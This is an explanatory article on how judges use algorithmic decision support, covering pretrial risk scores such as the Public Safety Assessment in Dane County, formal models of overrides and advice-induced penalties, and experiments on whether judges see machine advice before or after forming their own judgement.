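# Judges and AI decision support: how design divides judgement between human and machine

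## How machine advice enters a judge's decision

Judicial decision support is software that gives a judge something computed for the case at hand, such as a search result, a risk score, a suggested order or a draft ruling. Most of what researchers have measured comes from criminal courts in the United States, where judges see risk scores (estimates of how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again) when they decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Courts in Brazil and China have begun to use text-generating AI on the judgments themselves. Almost everywhere, the official position is that the judge still decides. How far this is true in practice depends on seemingly clerical details, such as what the printout or screen shows, when it arrives, and what happens if the judge does nothing.

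### One bail hearing, step by step

On 25 May 2018, after 11 days in jail, Eddie Armstrong, aged 27, came before Court Commissioner Brian Asmus in Dane County, Wisconsin. Commissioners are the judicial officers who hold first hearings there. Armstrong had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond, and the defence wanted a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no money down. According to WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019), a news report from the courtroom, Asmus called it "a close call", ordered the signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

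The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid for its development, and four American states now use it statewide. In Dane County, the jail sent over its list of arrestees each morning. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how court staff called assessors looked each person up in state and FBI records and typed the results into a program. Nobody interviewed the arrestees. The program needs only nine facts, which are listed in *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organization that trains courts to use the tool. One is age, and the others concern the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration. The program does not use race or gender.

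Each fact adds points towards as many as three scores. The points below come from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
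| Prior conviction | 1 | 1 for a misdemeanour, 1 for a felony | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court date, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date, older | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A 27-year-old with a charge pending, one missed court date in the past two years and no convictions gets three points out of seven for failure to appear and four out of 13 for a new arrest. If the same person were 22, the first total would not change and the second would rise to six. The program then converts these two totals to scales from 1 to 6, and the violence total to a flag that is either present or absent. Armstrong scored 4 for failure to appear and 3 for a new arrest, with no flag. Most people would call little of this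 AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, their review of the field, that the points appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

The scores are only predictions. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the tool does not recommend release or detention, and each court system has to write its own policy for turning scores into conditions. Dane County's policy was the Decision-Making Framework (DMF). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the DMF as a deterministic formula that combines the three scores with local factors, such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, and always gives the same recommendation for the same inputs. It could recommend a signature bond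 or cash bail in one of three bands, the highest above $2,500. For Armstrong, it recommended a signature bond with no conditions.

This step can contain a lot of policy, as is clearest in New Jersey, where the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. Staff compute the scores first and then check the charge. For murder and a list of gun offences, the recommendation is no release whatever the scores. Staff place most other defendants in a grid of the two scores, and certain charges then raise the result by a level, for example from a monthly phone call to a monthly phone call plus a monthly visit. New Jersey Courts (2022) changed the framework after a statute signed that June required a no-release recommendation for specific gun charges. A judge therefore sees "No Release Recommended" for a person accused of possessing a machine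 gun even if that person has the lowest possible scores, because the legislature requires that recommendation without any forecast to support it.

Current guidance takes the opposite approach. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* tells courts to use the local matrix only for choosing conditions of release, and to leave detention and charge-based "bump-ups" out of it. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also requires them to print all nine factor results and the three scores separately, which at least lets a judge distinguish the forecast from the rest of the advice.

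The hearing comes next. In Dane County it typically lasted three to seven minutes, in a session of 20 to 40 arrestees. In most cases the commissioner had already read the charges and the police affidavit, so he could have formed a first view without the printout. At the hearing he went over them again, usually with the printout beside them. The lawyers had received their copies minutes earlier. Greiner and colleagues watched commissioners ask the lawyers why their requests differed from the printout, and if nobody else mentioned the printout, the assessor in the courtroom often did. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the great majority of these cases, told the researchers that he started with the failure-to-appear score and the missed court dates behind it. He gave the violence flag little weight, and he paid less attention to the framework's recommendation because he doubted it was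 based on evidence.

Commissioners rarely if ever named a supervision level in their orders. When they didn't, the county's pretrial office automatically applied the level on the printout. The same printout was therefore advisory for bail, which a judge had to decide, but it determined the supervision level unless a human changed it.

### When the machine writes the ruling

Language model assistants enter a judge's decision in a different way, by generating research, summaries or drafts for the judge. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) distinguish predictive systems, which look for patterns in past data, from generative ones, which write text. They report that Chinese courts use software to find analogous cases and generate draft judgments, and that Brazilian courts are building their own generative systems. These systems are in demand because much judicial drafting consists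 of repeatedly producing nearly identical judgments.

Anyone who doubts a PSA score can redo the addition, although courts themselves may not score by hand, a rule meant to prevent slips. A draft ruling from a tool such as Learned Hand can't be checked this way, because it combines facts, law and outcome in prose that reads like a judge's, and choosing which facts to mention is already part of the judgement. No later event settles whether the draft was right, either. A risk score can be compared with whether released defendants return to court, but the legal correctness of an opinion is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, intrinsically difficult to measure. This is partly why they review only risk scores, and why findings about risk scores do not carry over to drafting.

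### Seven designs

The designs in use or under discussion fall roughly into an order, from those that hand over least to those that hand over most.

| Design | What the judge receives | What the judge must do for the machine's output not to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Search results, summaries, similar cases | Look for what the search left out |
| Prediction | A risk score | Set the score against the other facts of the case |
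| Recommendation | A suggested order | Choose a different order and, in some courts, give a reason |
| Draft for editing | A full text with outcome and reasons | Go back to the file, then rewrite the reasons as well as the result |
| Confirm-or-modify screen | An order already filled in | Change the entry when one click would accept it |
| Check after the decision | An alert that the judge's own draft is out of line | Keep the draft and defend it |
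| Machine decision with review | A decision already in force, if anyone challenges it | Reopen the case, often only once a party appeals |

Most rows have examples. For the recommendation row, for example, *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes a pilot in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak in which software analyses similar past cases and recommends a sentencing range, to make sentences more consistent. The last row has few examples of full judgments. Estonia, which is often linked to the idea of a robot judge, has officially stated that it is not developing one. Dane County's supervision levels do belong in that row, which suggests that determinative systems are more likely to arrive through minor defaults than through robot judges.

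The ordering is rough, as Chinese courts show. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026) describes systems that require judges to search for similar cases before ruling, and others that raise an alert when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, sometimes with a proposed correction. The search formally only provides information, but internal court authorities often define which cases count as similar, and a judge cannot follow contrary rulings they never see. The alert comes after the judge has formed a view, which should make that view harder to sway, but the judge must then justify the departure within the institution that wrote the norm. This may put more pressure on the judge than a suggestion at the start would have.

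Barysė and Sarel split adjudication into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it, and asked people how fair algorithms would be at each stage. Respondents generally considered algorithms fairest for acquiring information. People in legal professions rated them less fair for implementing decisions than other respondents did.

### What "the judge decides" leaves open

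APPR says that the final decision "always lies with the judge". This is correct as a statement about authority, which is what legal limits on delegation mostly concern. But it would be equally correct if a judge signed every recommendation unread or discarded them all. Researchers have to measure judges' behaviour to find out how judgement is actually divided between judge and machine.

The override rate, the share of decisions in which the judge departs from the machine's recommendation, is the easiest measure to count, but it is easy to misread because a judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that bail decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75 per cent when the judge had, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the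 advice. The change in agreement when the advice is shown, here 5.6 percentage points, is a much closer measure of its influence. Measuring this change requires a comparison group, and part of the change may come from lawyers who adjust their requests after reading the same sheet.

Neither number measures the quality of overrides, meaning whether the judge's departures turned out better than the recommended orders would have. Quality is hard to measure because outcomes are visible only for some decisions, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a judge overrides a recommendation of release and the defendant stays in jail, nobody observes what that person would have done outside. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one study of 62 judges that worked around this problem and found that only a subset of them did better than the algorithm they overruled.

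Another difficulty with the baseline is that a judge without a machine usually still gets advice. The same review recounts research from 1975 on bail hearings, which found that judges who said they weighed many factors appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Dane County commissioners normally ordered a signature bond whenever the prosecutor agreed to one. If a risk score shifts decisions in such a court, it may displace the prosecutor's influence more than the judge's.

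### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output despite available information that shows the error. Suppose a defendant's score counts a missed hearing against him, but the commissioner has a file showing that he was in hospital that day. If the commissioner, with five minutes for the case, sets cash bail because of the score, that is automation bias. Following a correct score is not automation bias, even if the commissioner gives it little thought.

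Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the evidence from courts, citing frequent overrides and a study in which the effect of recommendations shrank over time. This is good evidence against wholesale deference, but it does not rule out automation bias as defined here. A judge could override a third of all recommendations and still follow the mistaken ones, and override counts do not record which recommendations the judge could have identified as mistaken from the case file.

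Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement. It can happen even when the machine makes no error and the judge is paying attention. The same review lists several experiments that found anchoring in jurors and professional judges, including one in which irrelevant numbers influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions. A judge might receive a recommended range of three to five years, reject it as too lenient and impose six. If the judge would have imposed eight years without the range, the machine's advice shortened the sentence by two years, even though the court's records show an override.

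### Consistent, accurate, or both

Courts usually adopt these systems hoping for better decisions, which can mean more consistent or more accurate ones. Decisions are consistent when similar cases receive similar decisions, across judges and over time. They are accurate when they agree with a stated standard of correctness, such as later conduct or the legally right answer.

A decision-support system can make decisions more consistent but less accurate. Suppose ten defendants have identical recorded facts, but seven would return to court if released and three would not. A judge who hears all ten learns things the record omits, such as a new job, and releases six of the seven and detains two of the three, so eight decisions are right. If the court then adopts a rule that ties each score to one order, all ten defendants get the same order. Seven decisions are right if that order is release,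 and three if it is detention, so consistency is perfect but accuracy falls either way. Whether the judge was ever inconsistent depends on whether the new job counts, though a researcher who sees only the recorded facts will call the ten cases alike. A system can also improve accuracy while reducing consistency, as when only one of two judges who used to decide alike gets a good tool.

The standard of correctness also needs scrutiny. In October 2018 Armstrong missed a 10 a.m. hearing but turned up later that day, believing it was in the afternoon, and the court cancelled a planned warrant. Greiner and colleagues count a failure to appear only where the court issues a warrant, so his arrival that day probably determined whether his release counted as a success. Raw accuracy percentages also mislead when reoffending is rare. If fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend, a tool that always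 predicts good behaviour is right more than 95 per cent of the time but is useless.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three inputs to a prediction. X stands for the recorded facts, U for relevant facts that nobody recorded, and ε for noise, meaning cues such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue that carry little or no information. The tool's prediction depends only on X. The judge's depends on all three, so it could be more accurate than the tool's because of U or less accurate because of ε.

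The tool predicts moderately well. Accuracy is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail above a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

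Results are mixed on whether algorithms make better decisions than judges, and they depend on the tool. In one large bail study, judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with 48 per cent, so a purpose-built algorithm had a lot of room to improve on their decisions. The recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), tested in Wisconsin, did worse than the judges.

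Even if the answer to the other two questions is yes, machine advice may not improve judges' decisions, because a judge can ignore good advice or follow it in the wrong cases. According to the review, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few tools.

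## Formal models of how advice changes a decision

A judge who receives machine advice can make worse decisions than the machine would alone, and worse than the same judge would make without the advice. Simple models show exactly how these outcomes depend on which recommendations the judge rejects and why the judge accepts the rest.

### When overrides help

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where X again stands for recorded facts, U for unrecorded facts and ε for noise. Even when the inputs are the same, f and g can differ, because a judge may weigh the same record differently on different days or use very little of it. In one experiment they review, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

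An override is worthwhile when U changes the answer. Suppose the recorded facts put a defendant's chance of missing court at 40 per cent, and the court regards both kinds of error as equally bad, so the machine recommends release. The judge then learns that the defendant has just lost his home. She should override if this raises the chance to 55 per cent, but not if it raises it only to 45 per cent, even though the information is real and relevant. Noise can also push her estimate past 50 per cent, and she may be unable to tell it from real information.

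One way to compare the effects of unrecorded facts (U) and noise (ε) is to train an algorithm to imitate judges from the recorded facts, which removes most of both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Kleinberg and colleagues did this with bail data in 2018, the imitation reduced crime more than the judges it copied. We would expect this if noise harmed the judges' decisions more than unrecorded facts improved them. The result is an average, however, and some of the 62 judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did beat the algorithm.

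When only two orders are possible, every override of the machine's recommendation either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides increase the number of right decisions only if more than half of them fall on the machine's errors. In a hypothetical court, the machine recommends the right order in 70 of 100 cases and the judge overrides 20 recommendations. If she picks the 20 at random, she will correct about 6 errors and make about 14 right decisions wrong, leaving about 62 right decisions (70 + 6 − 14). If 11 of the 20 overrides fall on errors, the total is 72 (70 + 11 − 9).

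This is hard because most of the machine's recommendations are right. The judge in this court has to be more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the machine were right in 90 cases, she would have to be more than nine times as likely. A judge with a fixed ability to spot errors can therefore improve on a mediocre machine's decisions but make a good machine's decisions worse. When there are more than two possible orders, as in Dane County, where cash bail could be small or large, a judge can also rightly reject the recommendation and still choose the wrong order.

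The one-half rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose instead that the court counts misconduct after release as a harm of 3 and needless detention as a harm of 1. Overriding a "release" recommendation then prevents a harm of 3 when the judge is right and causes a harm of 1 when she is wrong, so it reduces total harm if more than a quarter of the people she detains this way would have misbehaved. Overriding a "detain" recommendation prevents a harm of 1 when she is right and causes a harm of 3 when she is wrong, so it reduces total harm only if more than three-quarters of the people she releases this way behave.

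This arithmetic holds for any data, provided there is an agreed standard of correctness. Whether a particular group of judges meets the condition has to be tested by observation, but a bail court cannot make the full count because it observes outcomes only for the defendants it releases (the selective labels problem).

### Advice that changes the judge's costs

The arithmetic above covers only judges who follow or reject advice on its merits. A judge may also follow advice because rejecting it is personally risky. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation that changes both the decision-maker's beliefs and how bad a mistake would be for them personally.

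A judge who has no such worry assigns a loss of 3 to releasing someone who then commits misconduct and a loss of 1 to detaining someone who would not have. If p is the chance of misconduct, her average loss is 3p from release and 1 − p from detention. The two are equal when p is 1/(1 + 3), so she detains anyone whose risk exceeds 25 per cent.

The model then adds a penalty for any mistake she makes by going against the machine's advice. If the machine recommends release and the penalty is 0.5, her loss from needless detention rises to 1.5, and her threshold for detention becomes 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or 33 per cent. She now releases a defendant whose risk she puts at 30 per cent. Without the penalty she would have detained him, even with the same forecast and the same estimate of his risk.

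A recommendation to detain lowers her threshold instead. If misconduct after a release against that advice adds 1.5 to her loss, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 1.5), or 18 per cent. Because her threshold is 33 per cent when the machine recommends release, she follows its recommendation for anyone whose risk of misconduct is between 18 and 33 per cent.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such penalties. The institutional reason is that a bad outcome attracts more scrutiny when the decision went against a recommendation. The other is loss aversion, the finding that people weigh losses relative to some reference point more heavily than gains of the same size. If the recommendation is the reference point and losses count one and a half times as much as gains, the penalties are exactly the 0.5 and 1.5 used above.

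McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that institutional pressure on judges is lopsided. The press may report a judge's decision to release someone against advice, but a judge who detains someone against advice will rarely be shown to have been wrong. The penalty of 0.5 for wrongly detaining someone against advice could therefore be close to zero in a real court. A "release" recommendation might still change a judge's decision by reducing the blame she would face for a defendant's misconduct. If that blame falls from 3 to 2, her threshold is 1/(1 + 2), which is again 33 per cent. McLaughlin and Spiess's equations only add penalties, so this is a variant of their model, but it may describe bail hearings better. They cite Alex Albright's work on bail in Kentucky as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

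A test of this model would have to vary the recommendation while holding the information fixed. A court could show judges the score in every case and randomly include or omit the recommendation. If judges who saw the same score decided alike with and without the recommendation, the penalties would be zero and the model would be wrong about that court. A difference would only partly support the model, since judges might treat the recommendation as information about local policy. To distinguish judges' fear of blame from a change in their beliefs, the court would also have to vary scrutiny, for example by auditing only some judges' overrides.

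The model also predicts that a judge who is certain of the right answer never follows wrong advice, because the penalty applies only to mistakes. This prediction is easier to refute, since the main version of the model fails if judges follow recommendations they know to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also describe a version in which every departure from a recommendation carries a fixed penalty, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. A duty to give written reasons is roughly this kind of penalty. If having to write reasons amounts to a penalty of 0.5 for the judge, her threshold for detaining against a "release" recommendation is (1 + 0.5)/4, or 37.5 per cent.

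### What to recommend and when to say nothing

The harm these penalties do depends on how much information the machine has. McLaughlin and Spiess use a stylised example in which each defendant has two numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The judge sees one and the machine receives the other, and the defendant will misbehave if they add up to 1 or more. With costs of 3 and 1, a judge deciding alone has an expected cost of 0.375 per case. If the machine recommends detention whenever its number is above one half, and the judge uses this advice well, the expected cost falls to 0.19.

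Now suppose she becomes so afraid of blame that she never releases anyone against a "detain" recommendation. The cost rises to 0.22, which is worse than 0.19 but still far better than having no advice. In this example, the benefit of the information far exceeds the harm from the distortion. The harm can exceed the benefit when the machine knows much less than the judge and the penalties are high. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in that case, every possible scheme of two-way recommendations can be worse than none.

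In this example, a machine that made the decisions itself would detain everyone whose number was above 0.25, which is three-quarters of defendants. If it instead advised a judge with no fear of blame, it should recommend detention for only half of them, because the judge would catch some of the dangerous defendants herself. If she is afraid to overrule a recommendation to detain, the machine should recommend detention even less often. A court is therefore likely to choose the wrong cut-offs if it sets them as though the recommendations took effect automatically.

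Where the judge already sees the full risk score, the model also implies that the court should not add a recommendation. The recommendation adds no information to the score, so it can only distort the decision. Dane County's printout included both a score and a recommendation. This conclusion holds only if the judge understands the score and shares the designer's view of how bad each error is. If judges are more cautious than a legislature wants, the legislature may intend a "release" recommendation to sway them, and McLaughlin and Spiess concede that it can then improve decisions.

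The most fully developed remedy is to withhold some recommendations. The machine recommends release at low risk and detention at high risk, and makes no recommendation in between, where the judge's own information is most likely to change the answer and a push in either direction does the most damage. In the two-number example without penalties, the best design divides defendants equally among these three groups. If judges fear going against a "detain" recommendation, both cut-offs move up, so the machine recommends detention less often.

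Withholding recommendations also gives the clearest condition for complementarity, where judge and machine together do better than either alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the judge faces no penalty when the machine makes no recommendation, some scheme of recommendations always does at least as well as the better of the two alone. If the machine never makes a recommendation, the judge performs as she would by herself. If it always recommends its own best decision, her overrides can only improve on the machine's performance, because the penalties deter her from overriding without good grounds. The designer can choose whichever of these schemes is better, or mix them.

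However, the proof guarantees only a tie, and it assumes a judge who draws correct conclusions from everything she sees, including the absence of advice from the machine. Real decision-makers often fall short of this. A review by Hemmer and colleagues, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite in later work, found 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

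The same idea applies when the court shows a score with no recommendation, since a judge may treat a high score as advice to detain. A court could show high and low scores and leave out the middle ones. This withholds information, so a judge with no fear of blame would be worse off. In the model, however, hiding a narrow range of scores can bring a net gain when the judge does fear blame. A court could test this by randomly hiding middle scores, provided it could measure the quality of decisions. Worse decisions in the cases with hidden scores would refute the claim.

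### Advice for people who comply selectively

A designer rarely knows what a judge fears or believes. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised November 2026), McLaughlin and Spiess therefore model how people respond to advice. For each case, they consider what the person would decide after a "yes" recommendation, a "no" recommendation or no recommendation. They assume that advice never pushes anyone away from what it recommends. Each person then either complies in a given case or ignores the advice, and the value of a recommendation depends only on the people whose decisions it changes. If judges would detain a certain group of defendants regardless of the recommendation, correct recommendations for that group don't improve decisions.

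To test this, McLaughlin and Spiess ran a hiring game with 1,083 online participants, none of them recruited as judges. Each participant made hiring decisions on 25 imaginary applicants and could win a $2 bonus for deciding correctly. Participants saw which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Everyone had a chart showing how job and personality type together determined whether an applicant was good. All the engineers were good, as were 60 per cent of sales applicants and 40 per cent of communications applicants, so a sensible participant would always hire engineers and want help with the rest.

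Type E shows how the designs differed. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so an algorithm designed to be right as often as possible recommends hiring type E. But two of the three good applicants were engineers, whom participants should hire whatever the algorithm recommends. Only one of the three non-engineers was good, so the "complementary" algorithm recommends rejecting type E and relies on participants to overrule it for engineers.

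| Algorithm | Advice by personality type | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | Hire B, C, D, E; reject A | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | Hire B, C, D; reject A, E | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | Hire D, E; reject A; silent on B, C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | Hire D; reject A, E; silent on B, C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

If participants had followed every recommendation, they would have been right in 76 per cent of cases with the predictive algorithm and 72 per cent with the complementary one. The complementary algorithm still gave better advice. Its users did better than unaided participants and better than any algorithm could have done alone, so the combination achieved complementarity. The two designs with the best results also had the most overrides, which is another reason not to treat a high override rate as a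 sign that advice has failed.

The design's reliance on selective compliance is also its weakness. The complementary algorithm is always wrong about type E engineers, so anyone who trusts it there does worse. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 gave at least one wrong answer about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clear only among the rest. A court that adopted such a tool would have to give judges some advice it knew to be wrong and explain when to ignore it. The game also had no public blame for mistakes, so it tested whether people can combine their information with a machine's but did not test the penalties in the earlier model.

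Designers usually have no chart like the one in the game. For them, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule based on the mistakes people make without help. Let κ be the probability that people accept contrary advice when their own decision would have been wrong, divided by the probability that they accept it when their own decision would have been right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the machine should contradict people's usual decision for a type of case when more than 1/(1 + κ) of those decisions are wrong. When κ is 1, people are as likely to accept bad advice as good, and the cut-off is one half, as in the override arithmetic. When κ is 2, the cut-off falls to one third.

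Bail data provide some support for this approach. Rambachan (2024), as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, found that an algorithm improved on judges when it replaced them only where they made systematic mistakes. The study's results for replacing them everywhere were ambiguous. The main obstacle in a court is again the selective labels problem. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. Dane County's printout violated this assumption because it set the supervision level by default as well as advising on bail.

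The assumption that advice never backfires is easier to test. It would be false if randomly chosen judges detained a group of defendants less often after a "detain" recommendation than after no recommendation. The rule for when to contradict people can also fail if the designer overestimates how selectively they accept advice. Suppose the designer sets κ at 2, but judges accept contrary advice equally often whether their own decision was right or wrong. In cases where 40 per cent of their decisions were wrong, contrary advice would then spoil more decisions than it corrected. With κ set correctly at 1, the rule would still work, but it would recommend contradicting judges less often.

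### When responsiveness itself changes

McLaughlin and Spiess also propose testing several algorithms on randomly chosen people, then picking the recommendation that worked best for each type of case. This method assumes that people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever the algorithm recommends in other cases. Their results cast doubt on that assumption. In the hiring game, the method selects the triage algorithm, whose users were right 78.8 per cent of the time, although users of the complementary algorithm were right 81.6 per cent of the time. The gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants probably treated the same recommendation differently depending on which algorithm it came from.

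Raji and Liu (2025) study this kind of change in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have disagreed with, and offer three models of how it changes from case to case. In the first, responsiveness rises with the share of her cases that come with a score, because she prefers to decide all her cases in the same way. In the second, it falls as the machine labels more defendants high-risk, because she can act on only a limited number of warnings. In the third, it falls as she sees the machine make mistakes.

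The first model implies that a trial of a scoring tool can miss the effect the tool would have if used in every case. In the model's simplest form, the judge ignores the scores until they appear in more than a certain share of her cases, and then always follows them. If that share is 60 per cent, a trial that shows scores in half of her cases will find no effect, but she will follow every recommendation if the court then adopts the tool for all cases. The Wisconsin trial showed the assessment in only about half of the cases. Its analysis assumed that seeing a score in one case does not affect decisions in another, an assumption that fails in all three of Raji and Liu's models.

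These are hypotheses about behaviour, drawn mostly from psychology and other fields such as medicine, and courts could test each of them. A court could randomly assign some judges to see scores in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters. If both groups were equally responsive, the first model would be wrong. Moving the cut-off for "high risk" would test the second in the same way. The third is harder to test in bail courts, because judges see only some of the machine's errors. They can see when a defendant absconds after a "release" recommendation, but not when they have followed a mistaken "detain" recommendation. If Raji and Liu are right about trust, judges should lose confidence in a lenient tool faster than in an equally inaccurate harsh one.

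## Experiments on whether advice comes before or after judgement

A judge who sees the machine's output first may form a different view of a case because of it, an effect that the models above mostly leave out. The simplest remedy is judge-first order, in which the judge records a decision before seeing the output. Researchers have tested this since at least 2019, nearly always on members of the public. It protects the first judgement fairly well, but the evidence is mixed on the final judgement, the one that matters to a defendant.

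### Judging guilt when the machine is wrong

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments that resembled a criminal trial. In the first, 150 people from Spain read three cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass), each with seven witness statements. All seven supported the same verdict, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Nobody told the participants how often the system was wrong.

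The advice-first group saw the AI's rating and clicked a button to confirm or modify it, using a screen modelled on RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool for prisoners in Catalonia. They then gave a final judgement of high, medium or low probability without the rating on the screen. The judge-first group did these two steps in reverse order. An answer counted as right if it matched the witnesses.

| Experiment 1 | Judge-first (74 people) | Advice-first (76 people) |
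|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice case: right with no rating on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct-advice cases: right in both with no rating on screen | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Wrong-advice case: right with the rating on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Wrong-advice case: gave the AI's answer | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were far more accurate than people who had. When the AI was correct, the advantage went to those who had seen its rating first. (The 35.1 per cent looks low partly because it counts only people who got both cases right.)

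The judge-first group then saw the wrong rating, and its accuracy fell from 66.2 to 43.2 per cent. This was not reliably better than the advice-first group's 34.2 per cent. Agudo and colleagues compared the judge-first group's last answers with the advice-first group's first answers because they wanted to test judge-first order against the usual confirm-or-modify screen. The gap between the two groups' last answers is even smaller, at 43.2 against 36.8 per cent.

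Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer at the confirm-or-modify step. By subtraction, 32 people in the judge-first group and 35 in the other must have chosen "medium", so the wrong rating mostly made people unsure. Counting only the people who followed the machine would miss most of this damage, since at least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly gave up their answer.

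Agudo and colleagues preregistered the second experiment, which had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries. They judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements, so each case had five clear ones, and asked for the judgement made without the AI on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the judge-first group gave an average of 18, and the group that had already seen the AI's rating gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the judge-first group averaged 80 and the other group 71. When the AI was right, the groups did not differ reliably, so the benefit of seeing good advice first did not clearly reappear.

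With the wrong ratings on screen, 31.3 per cent of the judge-first group and 29.5 per cent of the advice-first group were right in all three cases, while 21.1 and 24.2 per cent respectively followed the AI at least once. Neither difference was reliable. In both experiments, judging before seeing the advice protected the initial judgement much more clearly than the final one.

Judging first may have given some protection that the second experiment failed to detect, because the judge-first group gave its final answers on the coarse three-point scale. The final screen may also have weakened that protection, because it asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made that rating the default even for those who had already decided. A fairer test of judge-first order would show people their own answer on the last screen and ask whether they want to change it.

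It's also debatable whether the participants were wrong to change their estimates. Suppose someone thinks a defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty (odds of 4 to 1), and then a source that has separate evidence and is right two-thirds of the time suggests innocence. Such a source is twice as likely to suggest innocence when the defendant is innocent as when he is guilty, so the odds should halve to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The advice-first group's average was 71. In the innocence cases, the same calculation raises 18 per cent to 31, and the observed average was 28. If participants assumed that the AI had information the witnesses did not, they changed their estimates by about the right amount. If it had only processed the same statements, they had much less reason to change them. A judge can't weigh advice properly without knowing which of these is true, and she can at least find out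 from a printout that lists every factor behind a score.

### Forecasting what defendants will do

Agudo's participants could see from the evidence that the machine was probably wrong, but in bail decisions nobody can see the right answer in advance, and the machine's forecasts are often more accurate than people's. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this situation with 1,156 American online workers. Each worker read profiles of 40 real defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being rearrested before trial. Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if either happened and 0 otherwise. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.75.

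| Condition in the bail task | Average score |
|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 |
| Judge-first, before seeing the risk score | 0.772 |
| Risk score shown with the profile | 0.774 |
| Judge-first, after seeing the risk score | 0.782 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 |

People made their best forecasts when they judged first and saw the machine's score afterwards. This order also gave the best results in a parallel experiment on loans with 732 people. But the advantage over simply showing the score was small, and people still did worse than the score alone. Filling in the machine's forecast as the default answer did not give reliably different results from just displaying it.

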